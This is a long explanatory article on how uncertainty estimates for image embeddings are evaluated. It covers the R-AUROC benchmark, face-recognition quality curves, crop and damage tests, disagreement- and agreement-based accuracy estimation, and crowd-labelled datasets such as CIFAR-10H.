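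Adding 10 to all six values changes none of the eight comparisons, so R-AUROC stays at 0.75. In OOD detection, adding 10 to the uncertainty of every image from the new dataset could turn a poor score into a perfect one. An estimate that gives every new image the same high value gets an R-AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

The ideal score for R-AUROC also differs from the ideal OOD detector. Pignet and colleagues' argument about pairs requires only that an outcome be right or wrong, so it should apply to neighbours as well as labels. A score then does best on R-AUROC if it ranks images by their probability of having a wrong neighbour. That probability depends on the embedding and the classes, while the ideal OOD detector does not depend on either. It covers total risk, so it includes both blur in a photograph and the model's lack of knowledge about foxes. Kirchhof and colleagues likewise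 describe their target as the overall risk of a prediction, both aleatoric and epistemic.

Unlike OOD detection, R-AUROC still needs a class label for every test image, but most image datasets already have these labels. Kirchhof (2024) points out in *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* that asking many people to label each image instead would require new annotations for every dataset.

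### Why ranking and not calibration

A calibrated u(x) would equal the probability of an error, which nobody can know before choosing the task. A photograph of a gull might have a 5% chance of a wrong neighbour in a dataset with ten kinds of birds and a 40% chance in one with 200. If the eventual task isn't classification, even the range of the loss is unknown. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore ask only that u(x) rank the inputs in the right order. A user with some labelled examples from the final task can convert the ranking into probabilities later.

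Ranking also prevents a model from scoring well by stating the average error rate for every image, which gives a calibration error of zero but an R-AUROC of only 0.5. And it lets the benchmark compare probabilities with variances and other values that have no upper limit.

R-AUROC does not measure the overall level of u(x). Suppose a clinic rejects any image with u(x) above 0.5, and a new scanner makes every image harder to read. If u(x) ranks the new images perfectly but stays below 0.5 for all of them, R-AUROC is 1 and the clinic rejects nothing. A perfect ranking is enough for sending the worst 10% of images to a human, but a fixed threshold also requires a given value of u(x) to mean the same thing on new images as it did on old ones.

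### Eleven methods on birds, cars and products

Kirchhof and colleagues trained eleven kinds of uncertainty estimators on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes. They used two networks, a ResNet-50 and a medium-sized vision transformer, and repeated the chosen setup with three random seeds.

| Group | Methods | How they obtain u(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Ordinary classifier; InfoNCE | Entropy of the class probabilities; length of the embedding |
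| Probabilistic embeddings | MCInfoNCE, ELK, nivMF, HIB, HET-XL | Mostly the width of a predicted cloud around the embedding |
| Direct variance or loss | SNGP; loss prediction | Entropy after adding a variance to the logits; a small network that predicts the loss |
| Several predictions | Ensemble; Monte Carlo dropout | Entropy or disagreement of the predictions |

InfoNCE learns without class labels by making the embeddings of two random crops of the same photograph similar and pushing them away from the embeddings of other photographs. MCInfoNCE does the same, but represents each crop as a probability distribution instead of a single point.

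The test datasets were CUB-200-2011, which has photographs of birds sorted by species; CARS196, which has cars sorted by model; and Stanford Online Products. The classes are narrow, so a bird's nearest neighbour counts as right only if it belongs to the same species. The test splits held 100 bird species, 98 car models and 11,318 products, half of the classes in each dataset.

MCInfoNCE had the best average R-AUROC, 0.569, followed by loss prediction at 0.568. So when an image with a wrong neighbour was paired with one with a right neighbour, the first had the higher u(x) in about 57 of 100 pairs, where guessing would give 50. Kirchhof and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on part of the images from the test classes, and the entropy of its class probabilities reached 0.68. The embeddings transferred much better than the uncertainty estimates. The best ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet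 had a Recall@1 of 0.48, against 0.54 for one trained on the test classes.

The figure of 0.68 comes from one network with one simple estimate, so it isn't a ceiling. Kirchhof calls it a "loose bound", because the comparison model knew the classes and could use a different estimator on each dataset. In a small experiment, ordinary training on about two labelled images per new class was enough to match the best pretrained estimates. That means 200 photographs for birds, which many users could label in an afternoon, but 22,636 for products.

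Ensembles did poorly, although they had done well in many earlier tests on familiar data. This benchmark used a kind of ensemble that needs less compute, with ten final layers on top of one shared network. The predictions of ten separately trained networks can differ more for an unfamiliar bird, so the result is weak evidence about full ensembles.

Most models had an R-AUROC above 0.7 on ImageNet, their training data, but across all models and settings the rank correlation between R-AUROC on ImageNet and on the new datasets was only 0.09. Some of this may be noise, since the scores on the new data were close together. However, Recall@1 on ImageNet predicted Recall@1 on the new datasets, so the problem lies more in the uncertainty estimates than in the embeddings.

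This makes it important how the researchers chose their settings. They set aside a quarter of the classes in each new dataset for validation, then chose the learning rate, when to stop training and other settings by which model had the highest R-AUROC on those classes. Labelled photographs of birds, cars and products therefore influenced every network's settings, although no network was trained on them. Someone with only ImageNet would probably have chosen worse settings, so the scores near 0.57 are somewhat optimistic for a user whose data are entirely new. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest that such a user could choose a model by checking whether u(x) rises when images are cropped.

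The best evidence that R-AUROC measures something people care about comes from five other datasets, in which several people labelled each image. For each model, Kirchhof and colleagues computed how closely u(x) followed the disagreement among those people. Models with a higher R-AUROC tended to follow it more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Both measures were computed on these five datasets, so the result doesn't directly confirm the scores on birds, cars and products. It also compares whole models, so it doesn't show that the images with wrong neighbours are the ones people find ambiguous.

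### Different winners in OOD detection

Kirchhof and colleagues also tested the same models on OOD detection, checking whether u(x) was higher on birds, cars and products than on ImageNet. Estimates based on the entropy of the class probabilities or the length of the embedding now ranked best, including the two baselines, which had failed on R-AUROC. Methods that predict a loss or the width of a cloud were weaker detectors.

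The researchers attribute this to how networks embed unfamiliar images. An image with few features that the network recognises tends to get a short embedding, close to the origin, where the logits are nearly equal and the entropy is high. In the InfoNCE models, embedding length alone separated the new data from ImageNet with an AUROC of 0.73, even though the training loss does not depend on length. A short embedding suggests that birds in general are unfamiliar to the network, but it may do little to identify which bird photos are out of focus.

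Many real collections mix familiar and unfamiliar images. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore computed R-AUROC on test sets that were half ImageNet and half new data. SNGP and HET-XL, which had done well on both earlier tests, did well again. Most other methods ranked in the same order as they had in OOD detection.

To see why, suppose a test set has 1,000 ImageNet images, 800 of which have a correct neighbour, and 1,000 bird images, 500 of which do. The pairs that R-AUROC compares divide as follows.

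| Image with a wrong neighbour | Image with a right neighbour | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | ImageNet | 44% |
| Bird | Bird | 27% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 18% |
| ImageNet | Bird | 11% |

An estimate that is 1 for every bird and 0 for every ImageNet image orders the first group of pairs correctly and the last group incorrectly. The other two groups are ties, which count half. Its R-AUROC is 0.66, although it has no information about which birds are hard. So on mixed data, R-AUROC partly measures OOD detection, to an extent that depends on how much more often the model fails on the new images. Testing on the new dataset alone removes this effect.

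### Tests in image search and face recognition

Researchers checked u(x) against search results before URL. *Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2021) studied searching for images by caption and captions by image. It grouped queries by their uncertainty and found that results got worse as uncertainty rose. *Probabilistic Embeddings Revisited* (2022) compared probabilistic embeddings with ordinary ones on birds, cars, clothes and products. The probabilistic embeddings improved search for clothes and products, which have thousands of classes, but gave no clear gain for birds and cars. The predicted confidence was also useful for estimating image quality. Kirchhof and colleagues count this second paper among the studies that applied uncertainty estimates to new datasets but mainly evaluated the embeddings there.

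Face recognition has used such tests for longer, because almost everyone a system is used on is absent from its training data. The system compares the embeddings of two photographs and declares a match if they are similar enough. A separate algorithm gives each photograph a quality score, and a low score corresponds to a high u(x). The survey *Face Image Quality Assessment* (2020) describes Grother and Tabassi's method, the usual way to evaluate these scores. The evaluator combines the two photographs' scores into one score for the pair and plots a kind of risk-coverage curve, discarding the pairs with the lowest scores first.

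If the system fails to match 3% of the pairs that show the same person, a perfect quality score would discard exactly those pairs first, and the error would reach zero once 3% of the pairs were discarded. *Biometric Quality* (2020) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an ongoing comparison of face quality algorithms in 2019, using this perfect curve of error against the share of pairs discarded as the reference.

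These curves can also be misread. *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms* (2023) shows error rates that rise sharply towards the end of the curve, where so few pairs remain that a handful of errors largely determines the rate. *Face Image Quality Assessment* warns that straight lines between the points can mislead when an algorithm gives many photographs the same score.

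However, the face tests have an advantage over URL, because all quality algorithms on one plot are tested on finding the same mistakes by the same recognition system. They start from the same error rate, which depends only on the pairs and the matching threshold. In URL, each method trains its own network, which makes its own mistakes.

### Grading each model on its own errors

Suppose we add two blurry images, both with u(x) of 0.9, to the six from before. Model A finds a right neighbour for both blurry images, and model B finds a wrong one for both. The values of u(x) are the same in both models.

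| | Recall@1 | R-AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Model B has a much higher R-AUROC because its errors are easy to predict. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) raises this objection to AUROC for classification errors. Each model has its own set of right and wrong answers, so the models are scored on different problems and their scores aren't comparable. The paper considers such comparisons valid in most OOD detection, where the labels "known" and "new" are the same for every model.

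*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) argues for the area under the risk-coverage curve, which penalises a method for worse predictions, on much the same grounds as Jaeger and colleagues. If wrong neighbours count as errors, the formula from Pignet and colleagues gives an area of 0.25 for model A and 0.31 for model B. A lower area is better, so model A performs better on this measure.

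*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) defends AUROC. Across 484 classifiers, AUROC's rank correlation with accuracy was only 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. The paper also questions whether making more mistakes should keep a model from being judged better at uncertainty estimation if it ranks its own predictions perfectly.

The correlation shows that AUROC doesn't favour weak classifiers across a large collection of existing models. URL is a harder case because it tuned each method for R-AUROC. Across the settings it tried, Recall@1 and R-AUROC were negatively correlated in 15 of the 22 combinations of method and network. For HIB on the vision transformer, choosing the settings for R-AUROC instead of Recall@1 raised R-AUROC by 0.01 and lowered Recall@1 by 0.21. Easier mistakes needn't be the cause, because Kirchhof found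 that learning good embeddings and good uncertainty estimates can pull the shared layers of a network in conflicting directions, which could produce the same pattern.

Kirchhof and colleagues accept that uncertainty estimates depend on the model whose errors they describe, so they report Recall@1 next to R-AUROC. They also excluded models with a Recall@1 below 0.1 on the validation classes, but this still allows a model that gets almost nine out of ten neighbours wrong. Reading the two numbers together seems reasonable when one method is better on both, but it helps little in choosing between a method with better embeddings and one with a better R-AUROC. A fairer test in those cases would be to add several uncertainty estimates to one fixed embedding, as in face recognition.

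### What counts as a wrong neighbour

An image can have a wrong neighbour even when its own embedding is good. For example, a model might place a sharp photograph of a fox among the other foxes, but place a badly blurred badger in the same spot. R-AUROC then treats the fox as an error, and a low u(x) for the fox lowers the score. The face tests reduce this problem by using the quality of both photographs in a pair, whereas R-AUROC uses only the u(x) of the image whose neighbour the evaluator is looking up. Even an estimate that perfectly described each image on its own might therefore score below 1.

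R-AUROC also depends on the choice of classes. If the nearest neighbour of a gull image shows a similar species of gull, the match is wrong when the labels are species but right when the label is "gull", even though the embeddings and uncertainty estimates are the same. Kirchhof describes the birds, cars and products datasets as among the hardest for R-AUROC because their classes are so specialised. Even a sharp, well-lit photo of a gull may have a wrong neighbour because the network never learned what separates the two species. At the other extreme, if every label is "bird", no neighbour is wrong, so R-AUROC is undefined.

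Satellite images make the choice harder, since one image may contain several classes. Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, defined several kinds of match. Suppose an image shows forest and sea, and its nearest neighbour shows forest and a town. A lenient definition requires one shared class, so the match is right. A strict definition requires the neighbour to contain every class in the first image, so the match is wrong. A third scores the match by the share of the neighbour's classes that also appear in the first image, which is 0.5 here. For graded outcomes like this, they replaced AUROC with the coefficient of predictive ability, which equals AUROC when there are only two outcomes.

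For datasets that label every pixel, they also distinguished between what an image contains and where those things appear in it. Two coastal images with the land on opposite sides can match in content but not in layout.

Kondylatos and colleagues compared estimates trained on satellite or aerial images with ones trained on ImageNet. On new satellite and aerial datasets, the first kind did better under almost every definition, while the ImageNet estimates did worse than guessing. Under the lenient definition, the order reversed. They attribute the reversal to a lack of errors. When almost every neighbour shares at least one class, the score depends on a few failures. Someone who used only the lenient definition would have recommended the wrong estimates, so a report of R-AUROC should always include Recall@1 and a description of the classes.

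The level of detail in the training labels mattered less. When Kondylatos and colleagues merged 19 land cover types into five before training, the smaller networks gave better uncertainty estimates on most datasets, and the larger ones did about as well as with all 19.

### From a wrong neighbour to a wrong answer

People usually train a classifier or another small model on top of an embedding, so the value of R-AUROC depends on whether wrong neighbours predict that model's mistakes. Kirchhof and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that they do. The later model receives only the embedding, so by the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, it cannot recover anything about the image that the embedding has lost. They conclude that if the embedding is wrong, the prediction will be wrong in any later task.

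The theorem supports only part of this conclusion. If the embedding of a blurry photograph contains no trace of the animal's species, no classifier can recover it. But a wrong neighbour doesn't imply that the embedding has lost that information. For example, an embedding could be a single number, with three foxes at 0, 0.4 and 0.95 and three wolves at 1.05, 1.6 and 2. The fox at 0.95 and the wolf at 1.05 are each other's nearest neighbours, so both count as errors and Recall@1 is 0.67. Yet a classifier with a threshold at 1 labels all six correctly. Confusing a fox with a wolf also doesn't matter if the task is to tell mammals from birds.

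Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, take the variety of tasks into account directly. They call an embedding reliable for an image if models built on it do well on that image across many tasks. For a set of tasks $T$, the reliability of an image $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Reli}(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathrm{Perf}_t(x),$$

where $\mathrm{Perf}_t(x)$ is the performance on $x$ of the best model for task $t$ that uses the embedding. In their experiments, each task was to tell two classes apart. Ten classes give 45 such tasks, and each image takes part in nine of them. This yardstick is closer to what users want than a single neighbour is, but it requires labels and a trained classifier for every task.

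Their results give some support for using neighbours. They trained ten networks and compared the 100 nearest neighbours each network found for an image among 5,000 reference images. Images whose neighbours stayed the same across the networks tended to be more reliable. In tests on the dataset used for training, the rank correlation between neighbour consistency and reliability (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1) was between 0.17 and 0.42. The distance to the nearest reference image, a common score for OOD detection, was less dependable. Its correlation with reliability fell as low as −0.31, so in some settings images farther from their nearest reference image tended to be more reliable.

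Park and colleagues also prove that a stable neighbour limits how much the later predictions can vary. If some reference image stays within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ in every network's embedding, the variance of the predictions for $x$ is at most $(\sqrt{2}L\epsilon + \sigma)^2$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predictions for the reference image, and $L$ limits how fast a prediction can change as the embedding moves. With $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, the standard deviation for $x$ is at most about 0.19. The theorem doesn't limit the error, so all the networks could still give the same wrong prediction.

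Kirchhof and colleagues' second reply is empirical. Recall@1 and classification accuracy were so highly correlated across their models that they consider the difference negligible. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, which tested 26 models pretrained without labels. On ImageNet, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier and that of a simple linear classifier on the same embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.99.

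The agreement is weaker when users retrain the whole network for their task, which changes the embeddings. In that study, full retraining had the lowest average correlation with the other measures, at 0.79. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports a stronger claim by He and colleagues, that results with a linear classifier are uncorrelated with results after retraining. The reply therefore works best for people who leave the embeddings unchanged.

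Even there, a correlation across models doesn't show that neighbours and classifiers fail on the same images. Suppose a model's nearest neighbour is wrong for two of ten images, and a classifier on top of the model mislabels two others. Recall@1 and accuracy are both 0.8. An uncertainty estimate u(x) that ranks the two images with wrong neighbours highest has a perfect R-AUROC, but its AUROC for the classifier's errors is at most 0.75, and it is zero if the two mislabelled images have the lowest u(x).

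More relevantly, Kirchhof reports that R-AUROC was highly correlated with the usual AUROC for classification errors on ImageNet, where both scores are available. But this was on known classes, and the correlation of 0.09 between ImageNet and new data is a reason not to assume that the two scores agree elsewhere.

Kondylatos and colleagues tested the link between uncertainty and error on new datasets. For each dataset, they trained a separate model, gradually removed the images with the highest pretrained u(x), and measured that separate model's average loss on the rest. With estimates trained on satellite or aerial images, the loss generally fell as they removed more images, so the estimates helped find images on which another model did badly.

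The exception was Flair, a set of aerial images of France with a label for every pixel. The ImageNet estimates did best when the researchers averaged the loss over all the pixels in an image. But they failed when the researchers used the loss at the worst pixel instead, while the estimates trained on satellite and aerial images did almost ideally.

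## The view that no labels are needed at all

R-AUROC requires a class label for every new image, and often there are none. A conservation group with 100,000 photographs from wildlife cameras, for example, may want a model because nobody has time to label them. Several tests need only the images. In some, the tester damages an image and checks whether u(x) rises. In others, the tester counts how often several models give different answers for the same image.

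### Damaging the images

If we crop a photograph of a fox until little more than its tail remains, the crop contains less information than the full photograph, so the uncertainty estimate u(x) should rise. We can expect this without knowing that the animal is a fox. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore score u(x) by the share of images whose cropped version gets a higher value than the original, which would be 50% for random values.

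Models that did well on this test with ImageNet images also did well with birds, cars and products, and the two scores were almost linearly related. The cropping score on ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.54 with R-AUROC on the new datasets, while R-AUROC on ImageNet had a correlation of only 0.09. Someone with only the training data would therefore do better to choose a model by its cropping score than by its R-AUROC. On the five datasets with several human labels per image, where both measures used the same images, the correlation between the cropping score and R-AUROC was 0.71.

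The correlation of 0.54 covers every setting the researchers tried, including poor ones, and the test is less useful for choosing among the better methods. ELK on a vision transformer already scored 0.99 on new data, so a better method could hardly score higher. Yet no method in the benchmark had an average R-AUROC above 0.57.

The two measures can differ this much because the cropping test compares each image only with its own crop. Suppose u(x) measured only how much of the frame the animal fills. It would rise with almost every crop that still shows the animal, so its score would be nearly perfect. But it would also wrongly give a sharp close-up of a fox a higher value than a blurry fox in the distance. R-AUROC can detect this error because it compares different images with each other.

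Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, used more kinds of damage. Their u(x) came from a small network trained to predict a classifier's loss. They took photographs of birds, cars and products, none of which they had used for training, and blurred them, covered parts with grey boxes, zoomed in strongly or added random noise. The median u(x) rose with all four kinds of damage, and rose further as the damage got stronger. Of the four, only zooming had been part of the network's training. But a rising median across a dataset doesn't show that u(x) rose for every photograph.

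If an uncertainty estimate only needed to respond well to image damage, training on damaged images should improve it. The researchers tested this by altering half of the training images and measuring R-AUROC on the new datasets.

| Alteration | R-AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.608 |
| Blur | 0.609 |
| Small crops | 0.610 |
| Boxes over part of the image | 0.606 |
| Patch pasted in from another image (CutMix) | 0.575 |
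| Blend of two images (MixUp) | 0.552 |

Blur, crops and boxes made no difference beyond the variation between training runs, and mixing images made the estimates worse. Kirchhof and colleagues presume that artificial damage doesn't resemble the uncertainty in real photographs. Another possible explanation is that u(x) already responded to blur and boxes without the extra training, so there was little left to learn.

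Damage tests seem better at exposing bad estimates than at choosing among good ones. An estimate u(x) that falls as a photograph gets blurrier is flawed, but one that rises may still be useless for telling which of two sharp photographs of gulls is harder to identify.

### Finding the photograph behind a crop

Kirchhof and colleagues also suggest a way to compute R-AUROC without class labels. For each photograph, the evaluator takes a crop and finds its nearest neighbour in the embedding. The match is correct if that neighbour is the photograph the crop came from. The share of correct matches is a self-supervised Recall@1, meaning that the labels come from the images themselves. The rest of the calculation stays the same. Unlike the cropping test, this measure compares u(x) across different foxes.

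The researchers proposed this measure but gave no results for it. Finding the right photograph may not take the same information as recognising the animal. A very blurry fox in front of a red barn is easy to match with its source because of the barn, even if nobody could name the species. Matching can also fail when the animal is easy to recognise. Wildlife cameras often take several nearly identical photographs in a row, so a crop of one may match the next, which counts as an error although both show the same fox. InfoNCE and MCInfoNCE would probably also have an advantage, because their training makes crops of the same photograph similar.

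### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same kind of network twice on the same data, changing only the random starting point or the order of the images. They found that the two networks disagreed on unlabelled test images about as often as each was wrong. For networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from different starting points, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement 30.7%. When two networks disagree on an image, at least one is wrong, but this doesn't guarantee that the two rates match. Two networks that are each wrong on 30% of the images could disagree on anywhere from none to 60% of them.

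The researchers proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. The ensemble's probability for "cat" is the share of all networks from such training runs that answer "cat". The ensemble is calibrated if, among the images for which this share is 70%, 70% are cats, and likewise for every other share and class.

Take two networks that each answer "cat" with probability 0.7 and "dog" with probability 0.3, depending on the random seed. They disagree if the first answers "cat" and the second "dog", or the other way round:

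$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42.$$

If the ensemble is calibrated, the label is "cat" with probability 0.7. A randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 0.3 if the label is "cat" and 0.7 if it is "dog", so its expected error is also 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The ensemble's majority answer, "cat", would be wrong only 30% of the time.

Now suppose the image shows a fox. The networks still disagree 42% of the time, but the error is 100%. To see what went wrong, let $q_k(x)$ be the share of networks that answer class $k$ on image $x$, and $p_k(x)$ the true probability of that class. Then

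$$\text{disagreement} = 1 - \sum_k q_k(x)^2, \qquad \text{error} = 1 - \sum_k p_k(x)\,q_k(x).$$

Calibration makes the averages of the two sums equal. For a fox, $p_k(x)$ is zero for every class the networks were trained on, so the error is 1 whatever the networks predict. With two classes, disagreement between two networks can't exceed 50%, and it is zero if every network labels the fox "dog".

Even a moderate number of foxes makes the estimated error much too low. If half of a dataset consists of dogs and cats with 10% error and 10% disagreement, and the other half of foxes with 100% error and 42% disagreement, the estimated error is 26%, but the true error is 55%.

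The theorem doesn't require the new data to resemble the training data, as long as the ensemble is calibrated on the new data. Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched the error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

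Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. Checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the final version of their paper. Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration doesn't carry over to new data. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Calibration was worse there than on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, it got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, so the guarantee is weakest on the images where people would most want to use it.

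In the same experiment, however, the error rose almost linearly with disagreement, although the theorem couldn't explain why. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable warning sign for known classes in new conditions, but not a guaranteed estimate of the error.

The theorem is about a dataset's average error, and disagreement needn't match the error on a single image. In the example above, the error is 30% on a photograph of a cat and 70% on a photograph of a dog, while the disagreement is 42% on both. Jiang and colleagues note that such differences are common in practice and cancel out across the dataset.

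With two classes, the proof shows that disagreement equals error within every group of images with the same $q$. A calibrated ensemble is therefore wrong more often, on average, in groups where its members disagree more. This doesn't hold among foxes, because the error is 100% in every group. Disagreement can still serve as u(x) for foxes, but its ranking needs a different test, such as R-AUROC.

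### When agreement lies on a line

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to use agreement without assuming calibration. They built on an earlier observation by Miller and colleagues that plotting many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on a new dataset often gives points close to a straight line. Anyone with that line could estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on familiar data, but finding the line seems to require labels for the new data.

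Agreement gets around this. For each pair of models, Baek and colleagues measured the share of images with the same answer, once on familiar data and once on new data. Where the accuracies lay on a line, the agreement values lay on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. The lines are straight only after a transformation: if $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve, then

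$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new data}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar data}) + b,$$

and one can estimate $a$ and $b$ from agreement alone. For ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A model that is 80% accurate on ImageNet should then be about 71% accurate on ImageNetV2. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 69%.

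The table shows how well straight lines fitted some of the datasets. An R² of 1 means that all points lie exactly on the line.

| New dataset | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
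| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

On the datasets where the lines fitted well, the average error of the accuracy estimates was at most 2%. When accuracy didn't lie on a line, agreement didn't either, so a user can see from unlabelled data when not to trust the estimate. However, the method needs a collection of models, and the slopes matched only for neural networks. Other classifiers, such as random forests, often had straight lines too, but with different slopes for accuracy and agreement.

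This check probably wouldn't warn a user about foxes. Every dog-and-cat classifier has zero accuracy on them, but pairs of classifiers still agree on many answers, and those agreement values could lie on a line. The user would then get a plausible but false accuracy estimate. All the datasets in the table use the same classes that the models learned.

### Estimating accuracy in other ways

Other methods estimate accuracy from a single model's outputs. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, made thousands of datasets from labelled images by changing their backgrounds, rotation and colours. They measured a classifier's accuracy on each dataset and trained a second network to predict that accuracy from the average and spread of the dataset's embeddings. For a classifier trained on MNIST digits, the second network predicted 27.5% accuracy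 on photographs of house numbers; the true accuracy was 25.5%.

A simpler version of the method, which used only the distance between the training images and the new ones, underestimated the classifier's accuracy on images from the Caltech dataset. It predicted 80%, but the classifier reached 93%. These images have plain backgrounds, which made them unlike the training data but easy to classify.

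Average Thresholded Confidence, a 2022 method by Garg and colleagues that Kirsch and Gal discuss, uses only the model's confidence. If the model errs on 10% of familiar images, the user finds the threshold below which 10% of its confidence values on those images fall. If 25% of the values on new data fall below that threshold, the estimated error is 25%. These estimates also get worse as the new data become less like the familiar images.

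More recent methods use information from outside the model. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine a classifier's predictions with those of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and check how closely the classifier agrees with the combination. They point out that models may agree more while being consistently wrong, which an outside reference might reveal. Their estimates missed the true error rate by 6.53 percentage points on average, only slightly better than the next best method's 6.72. CLIP could in principle recognise a fox, but here it chooses only among the classifier's labels.

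Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, train an evaluator on the results of many models across many altered datasets, so that it can be adapted quickly to a new model. Its estimates of image classification accuracy were off by 3.8 points on average, while the alternatives were off by at least 9.7. It also worked for language models when only their text output was available, with an average error of 4.7 points on turning questions into database queries. The new dataset needs no labels, but adapting the evaluator to each new model requires that model's results on other datasets that have labels.

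*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) applies the same approach to radar, and most of its estimates of a detector's error rate were within 0.1 of the true rate. The method uses the class frequencies in the training data as its reference, which don't include unseen classes.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the assumption behind most of this work: the inputs may change, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. New classes can violate this assumption. If all the animals are dogs or cats, an orange one with pointed ears and a bushy tail is almost certainly a dog, but it probably isn't once foxes are included. Deng and Zheng acknowledge that their own method would still give an estimate on entirely different classes, "which is clearly incorrect".

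Even a perfect estimate of accuracy doesn't show whether a model gives higher uncertainty to the images it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose a model assigns an error probability of 0.1 to 500 images and 0.5 to another 500, for an average estimated error rate of 30%. If the model is in fact wrong on half of the first group and a tenth of the second, the estimate is exactly right but the ranking is backwards, with an AUROC for errors of only 0.26. A user who sent the 500 most uncertain images to a human would catch only 50 of the 300 errors.

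A small number of labels can help with both questions. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 20 to 100 labelled examples with 1,000 unlabelled ones from the same source. They used the probabilities from several classifiers to infer how likely each label was for the unlabelled examples, then computed the usual measures from these inferred labels. Their estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the labelled examples alone. The method covers accuracy and calibration error, and it should also cover AUROC for errors, because it works for any measure that compares a classifier's probabilities with labels. But the classifiers must already give a probability for each class, so using the method on foxes requires a classifier with a fox class.

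## The view that estimates must be compared with a known distribution

Researchers use wrong neighbours, blurred copies and disagreement between networks as proxies because nobody can observe the true uncertainty. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) warn that a proxy can become the definition of what it was supposed to test. If researchers keep only the uncertainty estimates that do best at OOD detection, "good epistemic uncertainty" comes to mean "good at detecting foreign inputs", and no result on that test can show that the estimates are wrong. R-AUROC carries the same risk, because Kirchhof and colleagues used it both to choose each model's settings and to compare the models.

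This matters when people read an OOD detection score as a general measure of what a model doesn't know. Evidential deep learning seems to detect OOD inputs well while estimating uncertainty poorly. These methods train a single network to output a distribution over the class probabilities, and the width of that distribution is supposed to express epistemic uncertainty. With two classes it is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) both give "cat" an average probability of 0.7, but their standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.05, so the second expresses less uncertainty about the 70%. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that when these methods do well on practical tasks, it is despite poor uncertainty estimates, and that they work more like OOD detectors.

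Kirchhof recalls being asked at a conference poster, "But how do you know that these variances are *correct*?" Answering this requires inputs for which the right uncertainty is known. Researchers have obtained such inputs either by collecting many human labels for each image or by generating the data themselves.

### Fifty people per photograph

CIFAR-10 has small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, paid people on a crowdsourcing site to relabel its 10,000 test images. Each of the 2,571 participants saw 200 images and clicked one of ten labels arranged around each. The researchers inserted an obvious image every 20 trials and dropped the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. The dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 labels, or about 51 per image. They chose CIFAR-10 partly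 for its low resolution, because people agree so often on sharp photographs that 50 labels would reveal little about which images are ambiguous.

The shares of the votes stand in for the true probabilities $p(y \mid x)$. If 30 of 50 people click "cat" and 20 click "dog", the entropy of the votes is

$$-0.6 \log_2 0.6 - 0.4 \log_2 0.4 = 0.97 \text{ bits}.$$

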